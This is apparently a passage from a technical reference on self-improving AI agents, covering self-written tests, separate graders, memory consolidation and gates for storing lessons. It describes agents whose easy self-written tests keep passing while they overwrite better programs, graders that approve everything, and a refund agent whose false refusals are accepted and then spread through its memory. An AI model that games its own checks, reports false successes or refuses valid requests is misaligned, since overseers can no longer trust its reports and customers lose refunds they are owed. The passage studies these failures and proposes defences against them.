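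A test pass rate and a game score measure different things, so a high pass rate alongside a low score doesn't prove that the agent made its tests easier. Comparing how the two change over successive rounds is more informative. In one DeepSeek-V4-Flash run on Breakout, the hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100% throughout, so it didn't reveal when the agent overwrote a better program.

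According to Guo and colleagues, weaker agents tend to damage strategies they have already found while their easy tests keep passing. Stronger agents are more stable, but their tests don't match the conditions in which the program will run. The Breakout figures only partly support this distinction. In a separate comparison, both MiniMax-M2.7, the lowest scorer, and GPT-5.5 lost more than half of their peak scores without a safeguard. MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 3.6 points to 1.3, and GPT-5.5 fell from 17.0 to 7.5.

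### The SEAL safeguard

Guo and colleagues propose a safeguard they call the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent keeps writing its own tests, but they no longer decide which program becomes the current one. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. The harness runs the current and new programs on a fixed set of hidden games. These differ from the games used in training, in the agent's tests and in the final evaluation.
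3. The harness accepts the new program unless its score is clearly lower. The permitted drop is either a fixed minimum or a fixed fraction of the current score, whichever is larger.
4. If the harness rejects the program, it restores the previous program and tests.
5. The agent learns only whether the harness accepted or rejected its submission.

The researchers compared SEAL with three safeguards that relied on the agent's own tests. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and another required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, both did worse than no safeguard for four of six models. The third restored the old program whenever the new one failed the agent's tests. The table shows average hidden scores over three runs and includes a version of SEAL that revealed the audit scores to the agent.

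| Model | No safeguard | Own tests with restoration | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Every model did better with SEAL than with no safeguard, and revealing the scores never helped. But the results varied a lot between runs. Doubao's best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart.

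The methods in these comparisons didn't all propose the same number of programs. Guo and colleagues also ran a smaller test, with four models, in which they did. The average final score was 7.7 with no safeguard, 13.9 when the agent used its own tests and could restore an earlier version, and 15.4 with SEAL. Agents that could restore an earlier version therefore got most of the gain without a hidden audit, and DeepSeek scored slightly higher with its own tests than with SEAL. The evidence that restoring earlier versions helps is stronger than the evidence that the audit must be hidden and external.

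On three other games, SEAL scored higher than running without a safeguard in nine of twelve comparisons and tied in two, but it can still accept a worse program. In one run, a new version raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the score in the final evaluation games fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected the next 19 proposals and kept the worse version. The small score drops that SEAL permits could also add up over many rounds, and even a properly run audit can become less informative with repeated use.

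Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason for wanting outside evidence. The rate at which a gate rejects harmless changes and the rate at which it accepts harmful ones must add up to at least 1 − d. Here d measures how differently the visible evidence behaves for harmless and harmful changes, from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete separation. If d is 0.1, the rates add up to at least 0.9, close to the total of 1 from tossing a coin. The result doesn't show that an agent's own tests are always this uninformative, and outside evidence helps only if it distinguishes good changes from bad ones better than those tests do.

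### A separate grader and its blind spots

Anthropic's Outcomes feature, announced in May 2026 in *New in Claude Managed Agents*, uses a grader to check an agent's work against a rubric written by the user. The grader runs in a separate context and doesn't see the agent's reasoning. If the work falls short, the agent receives an explanation and tries again. The default limit is three iterations and the maximum is 20, according to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*.

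*Outcomes*, a guide for developers (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), shows a grader checking a research brief on car-charging companies. The rubric required a company's profit or loss to come from its annual or quarterly report. The grader rejected the first version, which cited a news article, and the second, which cited a press release filed with the US financial regulator, then passed the third. It could open the cited pages, so it didn't have to rely on the writer's account of them. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader's most common failure is approving everything, and they advise rubrics that demand specific evidence.

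Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from the separate context and how much from the rubric or the extra revisions.

Using a separate context alone has had mixed results. It removed the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. In the essay experiment, the gap between the judge and human readers was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. The benefit was smaller in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which tested how well a model could find 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents. The model's score, which combines how many errors it found with how many of its reports were right, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance. A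 second review in the original session scored 21.7%.

A fresh context can't remove errors that the grader shares with the writer, and the guide uses the same model for both. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added a reviewer model from another company. One review by each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the new model, so the gain may have come from the new model being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining the two. Song also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

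A second grader helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. On the hard refund requests, the agent succeeds 20% of the time. If the shop stores a success only when two graders pass it, and each has the error rates from the earlier example, 84% of the stored successes are real when the graders' errors are independent. If both make exactly the same mistakes, the share stays at 53%. Graders that can't open the shop's database may both accept the same false claim that the refund went through.

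Outcomes also gives the agent much more feedback than SEAL does. Its detailed explanations help the agent fix its current work, but they also show the agent what this grader looks for. The shop could use the explanations for revisions but record an attempt as a success in the agent's memory only if it passes a database check that the agent can't see.

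## How wrong lessons accumulate in memory

A wrong lesson in memory can lead to others, because the agent also learns from the attempts that the lesson influenced. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes how storage can make a temporary problem persist.

### One false refusal and its descendants

Suppose the refund agent tells the kettle customer that her order does not exist, and the grader accepts this as a correct refusal. The error can then spread as follows:

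1. The agent stores a lesson: if an item is missing from the recent orders, tell the customer that the order does not exist.
2. Another customer asks about a lamp. The software retrieves the lesson, the agent refuses without opening the full order history, and the grader accepts the refusal again.
3. From the record of this second "success", the agent writes a new lesson: customers often confuse this shop with another one.
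4. A third customer asks about a toaster. The agent now has both lessons in its prompt, so it refuses and suggests that she try a different shop.
5. An operator notices the first lesson and deletes it. The lesson about confused customers stays in memory, and so do the records of three refusals. The next time the agent looks for patterns in its records, it can write the deleted rule again.

In one experiment, a shortcut for estimating map distances spread through an agent's memory in a similar way. Four different processes can make a memory worse:

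| Process | What happens | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The agent retrieves a wrong lesson and follows it | It refuses the lamp refund because of the kettle lesson |
| Reproduction | The agent writes a new wrong lesson from records that an old one influenced | The deleted rule comes back |
| Overgeneralisation | A correct lesson loses the conditions under which it holds | "Refund items under £10 without a photo" becomes "refund without a photo" |
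| Loss of detail | Rewriting removes the fact that made a lesson useful | "The account page lists only the latest orders" becomes "check order information carefully" |

Overgeneralisation and loss of detail can ruin a memory even if every verdict was right.

### Following a wrong lesson

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the harm from a single lesson by removing it. They used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must buy a product that matches a description. A model had turned 128 perfect purchases into eight workflows, in the style of Agent Workflow Memory. In one workflow, the agent was to go to the next page of results if nothing matched, with no rule for when to stop.

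With all eight workflows, an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini made 7 perfect purchases in 50 tasks and turned the page 421 times. Without the page-turning workflow, it made 14 perfect purchases and turned the page 181 times. Removing the same workflow raised the number of perfect purchases from 18 to 23 for an agent built on GPT-5-mini. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but both agents turned fewer than half as many pages without the workflow. The harmful workflow came from purchases that really were perfect, so a better grader would not have prevented the problem.

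In a smaller test, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. Both skills in a pair covered the same kind of task, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. On 30 tasks, the agent's success rate was 23% with no skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The difference between 23% and 20% is about one task, so this test provides little evidence about whether wrong skills are worse than none. The difference between correct and incorrect skills was much larger, at about six tasks.

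### Writing an old error anew

Wang and colleagues use the term "error reproduction" for when an error returns in a newly written lesson. A stored lesson influences an attempt, the software saves a record of that attempt, and a model later draws a new lesson from the record. The model can repeat the error even if it never sees the original lesson. Deleting a wrong lesson therefore leaves in place the lessons derived from it and the records of the attempts it influenced. An operator can delete the derived lessons too, but has to find them first.

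Zhang and colleagues describe a case of a model turning its own mistakes into a lesson. GPT-5.4 worked through 200 grid puzzles and could update its memory after each one. The researchers showed it its failed attempts as well as its successful ones, expecting it to remove bad lessons. At the end, two of its five lessons described a rule for shifting the strokes of "glyph-like" objects, but none of the puzzles used such a rule. The researchers traced these lessons to a line of code that recurred in the model's failed programs and erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model had apparently recorded this mistake as a pattern in the puzzles.

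To check on a larger scale whether harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons, Wang and colleagues traced how lessons descended from earlier ones in six combinations of model and benchmark. They counted a lesson as the parent of a new one if it was in the prompt during the attempt from which the agent drew the new lesson. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on those where it did not. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based simulation.

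Reproduction would explain this result, but task difficulty could too. If parents and descendants both concern difficult tasks, the agent will often fail when it retrieves either, even if both lessons are true. The flags are also noisy, because a lesson needed only three retrievals to qualify. If an agent succeeds half the time, a harmless lesson retrieved on three tasks has a 50% chance of being flagged, because it is flagged if the agent solves at most one of them. Wang and colleagues present the result as an association and say they have not checked the totals against the detailed logs. Reproduction is a credible mechanism, but this test does not show how common it is.

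### How correct lessons go bad

Consolidation can damage lessons that started out correct. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times while seeing the same puzzle, whose rule was to recolour the largest object. An early version of the lesson mentioned maximum size. The final version was an instruction to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute". This was still true, but it didn't specify the attribute, so it no longer helped solve the puzzle.

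Overgeneralised lessons can mislead an agent. One lesson from ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated school science experiments, was that a lighter, fire or oven might be necessary to change the state of a substance. This advice is useful for boiling water but would hinder an agent trying to freeze it.

Rewriting can also fill a memory with copies of one piece of advice. In an ALFWorld experiment, a memory had 42 varied lessons after 20 updates, including one that explained why cooling an object is usually simpler than heating it. After 200 updates it had 38 lessons, and 21 of them told the agent to light its targets with a desk lamp. Only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. Two of the other lessons were identical to each other, and the advice about cooling was gone.

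Ratings may not reveal such decay. The ExpeL method lets a model vote for lessons and edit them. In a run that Zhang and colleagues examined, the top lesson began as specific advice about examining objects and ended as a recommendation to prioritise actions that advance the current goal. By then it had 99 votes, but the total included votes for earlier versions and one for each edit, so an operator who trusted it would have kept a lesson that no longer offered useful guidance.

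### The rise and fall of usefulness

To see how these changes affect performance over time, Zhang and colleagues tested memories on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and AppWorld. They also built ARC-AGI Stream, a benchmark of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles belong to six families, which differ in how they select objects, for example by colour or size. Because the researchers knew each puzzle's family and correct solution, they could see when a lesson mixed up different kinds of puzzle. In most of these experiments, the memory came from successful attempts or correct solutions, so bad examples could not explain a decline.

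Memory often helped at first and then became less useful. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and declined until the experiment ended at 100, sometimes falling below the score without memory. On WebShop, an agent scored 0.64 with workflows from 8 examples but only 0.20 with workflows from 128, the same as with no memory.

The ALFWorld memory that filled up with lamp advice began as ten lessons written by GPT-5.4. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, then updated it 200 times. An agent built on Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of the 48 test tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 without memory. Part of this decline may have occurred because a weaker model was updating a stronger model's notes.

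Stronger models with more control over their memory still lost ground. The researchers gave four models a general-purpose coding harness, in which they could inspect, revise and delete their own lessons, and tested them on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
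| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

These figures exaggerate the decline somewhat. The best of several noisy scores is partly luck, so later scores tend to be lower even if the memory has not changed. The same problem affects the paper's comparison of seven published memory methods, which reports each method's drop from its peak. This drop can never be negative, so finding one for every method is weak evidence by itself. But some of the drops are too large to dismiss. The scores of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell by 11 puzzles out of 50, and DeepSeek finished below its score without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its own.

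Prompt length does not seem to be the cause. Accuracy fell by less than four points when the researchers padded prompts with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens (short pieces of text).

Records of past attempts were often more useful than lessons drawn from them. In four repeats on ALFWorld, an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini solved 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with records in its prompt. Each record was a summary of a single attempt, and no model had merged them. The best of three consolidation methods, Agentic Context Engineering, reached 75.3%. Results on AppWorld were mixed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, Agentic Context Engineering solved 74% of tasks and the best method based on records solved 70%.

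### Failures on the problems behind the memory

The most striking experiment tested a memory on the same problems it came from. Zhang and colleagues took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through them ten times and updated its memory after each puzzle, with the correct solution in view. With the resulting memory, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it solved 18. In ten repeats of the experiment, the averages were 55.8% with updates after each puzzle and 70.0% with all the puzzles together. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in its results 54% is the success rate.)

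The fall from 100% to 54% overstates the damage, because the researchers selected puzzles that the model had already solved, and some of those solutions were probably lucky. They also tested all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory. Its average success rate on these was 58.5%. If the 33 included the original 19 and GPT-5.4 had solved those every time, the average would have been at least 79%. So it would probably have failed some of the 19 on a second try, even without a memory.

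The wider set is better evidence that the memory did harm:

| Memory | Average success (pass@1) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one pass, average success had barely changed, but the model never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles. Chance can't explain this, because a model with a 50% chance of solving a puzzle would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. The model solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time. The average alone would have hidden that memory made the model more reliable on most puzzles but unable to solve the rest.

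For example, after ten passes through the 19 puzzles, which came from all six families, one of the memories contained a single lesson, which told the model to find a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle whose rule was to erase all objects of one colour. Without memory, the model wrote a program that was correct on all ten test grids, but with the lesson it treated the coloured object as a frame and its program failed on all ten.

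### What in the update does the damage

An agent that updates its memory after every task can lose information in three ways. It can leave something out when it first writes a lesson, let earlier lessons bias the next one, or damage an old lesson by rewriting it. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change during an update. The model updated its memory after each of 400 puzzles, and the researchers then tested it on new puzzles from the same families. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the test puzzles.

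| What the model could do in an update | Accuracy | Change from default, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons (default) | 43.2% | 0 |
| Add lessons only, with earlier lessons visible | 50.0% | +6.8 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% | +20.8 |
| Add lessons only, with earlier lessons hidden | 70.0% | +26.8 |
| Keep the puzzles and solutions, and write no lessons | 76.6% | +33.4 |

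The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table supports this only weakly. Forbidding it raised the score by 6.8 points, which equals the standard deviation of the default score over ten runs. The researchers also tried batches of eight puzzles and let the model choose when to consolidate. Forbidding rewriting raised the final score in all four combinations, by 6.8 to 18.2 points, so it probably does help. In the table, however, deleting lessons or hiding earlier ones raised the score more.

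Hiding earlier lessons also has a drawback, since the model can't see what it has already written. With batches of eight, it accumulated almost five times as many lessons, which eventually no longer fitted in the prompt. Halfway through, accuracy was 56% with the earlier lessons hidden and 58% with them visible. The 26.8-point gain therefore applies to an agent that updates after every task and may not hold for one that updates less often. Updating less often also helped by itself. In the default setting, consolidating 32 puzzles at a time raised final accuracy from 43.2% to 59.0%.

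The researchers attribute the remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, to information lost when the model first writes a lesson. But the 76.6% was measured with each solution stored as a program. With solutions stored in ordinary language, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with the added lessons. The gap may therefore come more from translating code into words than from generalising.

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and making consolidation optional. When an agent could keep, delete or consolidate records, it mostly kept them. The kept records alone gave nearly all of the benefit, while the lessons alone gave none. Choosing when to consolidate seems to matter less than having the records. In the repeated runs, agents that chose when to consolidate did better than agents forced to do so after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but with batches of eight they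 did worse (39.8% against 47.8%).

These puzzle records contained correct solutions, but the refund agent's records would include false refusals that the grader had marked as successes. Keeping those records unchanged would preserve the errors too.

### Guidance that the agent discards

Wang and colleagues also keep the records, but their agent still draws lessons from them. It writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards, a design they call Anti-Persistence. For each task, the agent:

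1. Looks up the results of up to ten similar past tasks and chooses how to use its experience. It can read the records directly, extract useful actions from successes, make a plan from successes, or write warnings based on failures.
2. Retrieves up to five suitable records, plus one success for contrast if it is writing warnings, and writes the guidance if it has chosen to.
3. Attempts the task with the guidance or the records in its prompt.
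4. Saves the record, the outcome and the choice it made, and deletes the guidance.

For a lamp refund, the agent might retrieve the record of the failed kettle request and write a warning to open the full order history before refusing. For a toaster refund the next day, it would start again from the records.

The agent usually makes the choice in step 1 by scoring each option on its past results, with a bonus for options it has rarely tried:

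score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks the agent found, and n is the number of those in which it used that option. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the agent made an extra model call to write guidance. More similar and more recent tasks get more weight in the average. If the agent finds ten similar tasks, an option it used in two of them gets a bonus of 0.54, and one it used in four gets 0.38.

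The researchers tested this design with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice attempts. The researchers then froze its memory and tested it on tasks it had not practised. The table shows averages across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent keeps | Average success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | Not compared |
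| Lessons | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Records | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 9.3 |

Despite the paper's title, agents that stored lessons did better than agents without memory in all nine combinations. Records helped more on average than stored lessons, and temporary guidance drawn from records helped most. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that lessons written from all the evidence at once are better than lessons revised after each task. The savings in model calls were too small to matter much.

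A more direct test compared Anti-Persistence with a version that stored its guidance for later tasks. Storing the guidance lowered success in all four combinations tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. The largest drop was for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% it achieved without memory. This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm in these settings, but it does not show that reproduction was responsible, because old guidance can also mislead an agent directly or crowd out something more useful.

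Another experiment suggests that plausible lessons can directly do a lot of harm, even when they don't lead to new lessons. Wang and colleagues gave the Anti-Persistence agent an extra set of lessons on WebShop that GPT-5.5 had checked, and its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The set never changed, so new lessons joining it can't have caused the fall. This was one comparison without a measure of uncertainty.

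Temporary guidance does not fully end the cycle. If it leads to a false refusal, the record stays in memory and may influence guidance for a later customer. The agent also has to work out useful lessons again for each task, even when an earlier version was correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that outside checks could eventually show which lessons are safe to keep.

### A simple model of the error stock

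A small calculation shows why it matters whether wrong lessons produce new ones. The model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from either study. Let E(t) be the number of wrong lessons in memory after t attempts. Then:

E(t+1) = (1 − r) × E(t) + (1 − c) × (u + g × E(t))

In this formula, u is the number of fresh errors per attempt, and g is the number of new errors each old error causes per attempt. A check catches a share c of all new errors before storage, and cleaning removes a share r of the old errors after each attempt.

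Suppose u is 0.2, g is 0.1 and r is 0.05, and the memory starts empty. On average, one attempt in five then adds a fresh error, and each stored error causes another about once every ten attempts.

| Share caught before storage (c) | Wrong lessons after 50 attempts | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | Growth keeps accelerating |
| 0.5 | 5 | The number rises by 0.1 per attempt |
| 0.8 | 1 | The number levels off at about 1.3 |

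Most of the 42 errors in the first row were caused, directly or indirectly, by earlier errors. If old errors caused no new ones (g = 0), there would be fewer than four after 50 attempts. Deleting half of the 42 once would not help for long, because the number would return to 42 after about 13 more attempts.

To find when the stock stays bounded, collect the terms that contain E(t):

E(t+1) = (1 − r + (1 − c) × g) × E(t) + (1 − c) × u

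The number of wrong lessons levels off only if the factor in front of E(t) is less than 1, which means:

r > (1 − c) × g

Cleaning must therefore remove old errors faster than those errors get new ones past the check. If it does, the stock settles at:

(1 − c) × u / (r − (1 − c) × g)

With these values and no check, the number of wrong lessons would level off only if r were above 0.1. With r at 0.05, the check would have to catch more than half of new errors for the number to level off. Reducing fresh errors lowers the number of wrong lessons but does not affect whether it levels off. Halving u would leave 21 wrong lessons after 50 attempts instead of 42, and the number would still grow at an increasing rate.

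The model omits several things that matter in practice. An agent retrieves only a few lessons for each task, so errors can't keep multiplying at a constant rate as the memory grows. The model also assumes that the check catches inherited errors as easily as fresh ones, although a grader that accepted one false refusal will probably accept the next. It treats every error as equally harmful and leaves out the correct lessons that a strict check would reject. It also has no term for correct lessons that become wrong when rewritten, the main problem in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

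It also gives only averages. With a 20% chance of a new error on each attempt, about one agent in nine would make no new errors in its first ten attempts, while one in five would make an error on the first. An error made that early could spread through the rest of the learning run.

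## Checking and removing lessons

In the model of the error stock, checking lessons before storing them and cleaning the memory later limit the number of wrong lessons. An operator can also intervene when the agent retrieves a lesson, or restore an earlier version of the memory once harm becomes visible.

| When | What to check | Evidence | Cost | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before storage | Whether the lesson helps where it should and does no harm elsewhere | Attempts with and without the lesson | Dozens of attempts per lesson | Situations that the tests leave out |
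| At retrieval | Whether the lesson fits the current task and has a good record | The request and the results of earlier uses | A small check on every task | Wrong lessons that seem to fit |
| In a later audit | Whether the lesson matches what happened | Logs of past sessions | Rereading the logs | Errors that the logs can't reveal |
| By rollback | Whether results got worse after a change | Saved versions and a history of results | Storage, and the loss of good lessons written since | Harm done before anyone noticed |

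### What one added lesson does

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, began by measuring the effect of a single untested lesson. After each attempt, an agent wrote a lesson in ordinary language. The researchers compared the agent with and without that lesson on four groups of tasks:

- Replays: the original task and slight variations of it.
- Related tasks: tasks with different details in which the lesson should help.
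- Near misses: tasks that look similar but call for different behaviour.
- Solved tasks: tasks from the archive that the agent could already do.

Many lessons raised scores on related tasks but lowered them on near misses, which were tasks just outside a lesson's scope where the agent applied it anyway. Broad lessons without clear conditions did more harm than specific ones, both on near misses and on solved tasks. Errors accumulated as the researchers stored more lessons, especially when they kept every lesson that had improved its original task. An agent that tests a lesson only by retrying its original task would therefore miss most of this harm.

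The researchers also rewrote some harmful lessons with narrower conditions and found that many kept their benefits and did less harm. The test favored the rewritten lessons, because the researchers revised them to avoid failures seen on near misses and then scored them on those same near misses.

### The falsification gate

Tang and colleagues built a gate that treats each lesson as a hypothesis and tries to refute it before it is stored. A lesson must have four parts: a condition for using it, a change in behaviour, an effect that a program can observe, and a grader. In one example, the condition is a request for a round-trip flight that gives both dates. The agent must then select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching, and the observable effect is a search that contains them.

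The gate works as follows:

1. After an attempt, a model proposes up to three lessons in this form.
2. The software gathers 8 related tasks, 16 tasks likely to expose overreach (mostly near misses) and 16 solved tasks. It takes them from the archive, from variations of the original task and from a model's suggestions, and keeps only those that a grader can score reliably.
3. The agent attempts the tasks with and without the lesson, which exists only in a temporary copy of its memory.
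4. The software stores the lesson if it passes all three tests below.
5. If the lesson helps enough but fails another test, the software looks for a narrower condition that would exclude the failures. If it finds one, it rewrites the condition, gathers new test tasks and repeats the tests once.
6. Otherwise it rejects the lesson and leaves the memory unchanged.

The three tests are:

average gain on related tasks ≥ 3 percentage points

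share of overreach tasks that fail ≤ 5%

average loss on solved tasks ≤ 1 percentage point

An overreach task fails if the agent's score drops at all or the expected effect doesn't occur. The average loss excludes improvements, so a gain on one solved task can't offset a loss on another.

### A refund lesson at the gate

Suppose a customer reports a broken £6 mug. The refund agent refunds it without asking for a photo, which the shop allows for items under £10, and then proposes a lesson: if an item arrived damaged, refund it without a photo. The lesson is meant to stop the agent from asking for photos the shop doesn't need.

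| Test | Lesson as proposed | Lesson limited to items under £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Related requests solved | 5 of 8 without it, 8 of 8 with it | 5 of 8 without it, 8 of 8 with it |
| Overreach requests that fail | 4 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Solved requests lost | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Result | Narrow the condition | Store |

The related requests all concern cheap items, so the lesson appears to work very well on them. The overreach requests include one about a cracked £40 lamp, and the agent now skips the photo that the shop requires for it. All the failures involve items that cost £10 or more, so limiting the lesson to items under £10 removes these failures.

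The gate can do this only if its grader checks for the photo as well as the amount refunded. The narrowed lesson can still be wrong in an untested case. For example, if the shop applies its £10 limit to the whole claim, the agent will mishandle a customer with two broken £6 mugs.

The gate should also stop the false rule that an item missing from the recent orders was never bought. An agent that follows this rule refuses valid refunds, so a database check would show no gain. But the rule could pass with the lenient grader that accepted the first refusal.

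### How well the gate worked

Tang and colleagues tested the gate on web, app and customer-service benchmarks. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, their agent solved 39.8% of WebArena tasks and completed 78.8% of goals on AppWorld. Agentic Context Engineering, which revises its stored advice without such a gate, reached 26.4% and 68.2% with the same model. On τ-bench, their agent's pass@1 was 72.4% for retail tasks and 48.7% for airline tasks, compared with 66.5% and 45.6% for Agentic Context Engineering. These models are old, and the two systems also differ in ways other than the gate.

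The researchers then removed one part of their system at a time, which is a better test of what the gate contributes. In the table, "harmful lessons" means the share of stored lessons that lowered scores on tasks set aside for checking.

| Version | WebArena success | Overreach failures | Loss on solved tasks | Harmful lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.8% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Lessons without the four-part form | 35.6% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
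| No tests on related tasks | 36.8% | 11.9% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| No overreach tests | 37.4% | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| No tests on solved tasks | 38.2% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing of conditions | 37.1% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| A language model as the grader | 36.7% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| No monitoring after storage | 39.0% | 7.4% | 2.6% | 6.5% |

Without the overreach tests, the share of harmful lessons almost tripled, but success on WebArena fell by only 2.4 points. An operator who watched only the success rate could easily overlook the increase in harmful lessons. When a language model replaced the benchmarks' own checks, nearly as many harmful lessons got through as with no overreach tests. Removing the four-part form reduced success the most, so some of the system's advantage comes from how it writes lessons.

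In one run, the gate stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on related tasks but failed an average of 22.8% of their overreach tests. A rule based only on gains would have stored those 101. The stored lessons failed 1.28% of their overreach tests, but part of the gap between the two groups exists because the gate used these same scores to sort them. The paper doesn't explain why the stored lessons had any failures. Under the default settings, they should have had none, because one failure in 16 is 6.25%, above the 5% limit.

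Passing all 16 tests also doesn't show that a lesson rarely fails. If the tests were a random sample, the lesson's true failure rate could still be as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take 59 clean tests to bring that limit below 5%. The gate's tests are harder than a random sample, since the software picks the tasks most likely to cause trouble. With about eight tests per lesson, this targeting exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as random choice. The paper gives a mathematical guarantee for a stricter gate that allows for sampling error, but the experiments used the observed rates without this allowance.

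Chance can also make the gate reject good lessons. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of attempts at every overreach and solved task, and a new lesson has no effect on any of them. If the agent attempts each task once with the lesson and once without, there is a 4.75% chance per task that it will succeed without the lesson and fail with it. Over all 32 tasks, the chance of at least one such loss is 79%, and one is enough to block the lesson. Tang and colleagues reduce this noise by using the same random settings for both attempts where the benchmark allows it.

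The gate needs 80 attempts to check one proposed lesson, because it runs forty test tasks both with and without the lesson. A narrowed lesson needs another set. An operator could avoid some of these by reusing results from the attempts made without the lesson, as long as the memory had not changed since. For the web tasks, Tang and colleagues count about 78,000 model calls and 110,000 grader runs. A web attempt usually takes several model calls, so these totals are hard to reconcile with a fresh attempt for every test, even if the software runs more than one check per attempt.

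### Checks when the agent uses a lesson

A stored lesson has to match the current task before the agent uses it. In Tang and colleagues' system, a small model or a fixed rule compares the task with the lesson's condition. For the mug lesson, it would check that the customer reports damage and that the item cost less than £10. This check takes little compute, but a lesson with a wrong condition will pass whenever the task meets that condition.

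The software also keeps a violation score for each lesson. After each use, it updates the score:

new score = ρ × old score + (1 − ρ) × violation

Each time a lesson is used, the violation value is 1 if the expected effect didn't occur or the task went badly, and 0 otherwise. The constant ρ sets how slowly past violations lose weight in the lesson's score. When the score rises above 0.10, the agent stops retrieving the lesson, which remains in the archive for inspection. If ρ is 0.9, one violation raises a lesson's score from 0 to exactly 0.10, and a second soon afterwards stops its retrieval. Without this monitoring, the share of uses in which a lesson didn't have its expected effect rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

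The score can also penalize lessons that didn't cause the failure. The agent can have up to five lessons in its prompt, and one bad result may count against all of them. If every failure counted as a violation, a good lesson would average a score of about 0.20 on hard requests that the agent fails 20% of the time for other reasons. The agent would soon lose its lessons for the tasks where it needs help.

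### Reviewing notes against the log

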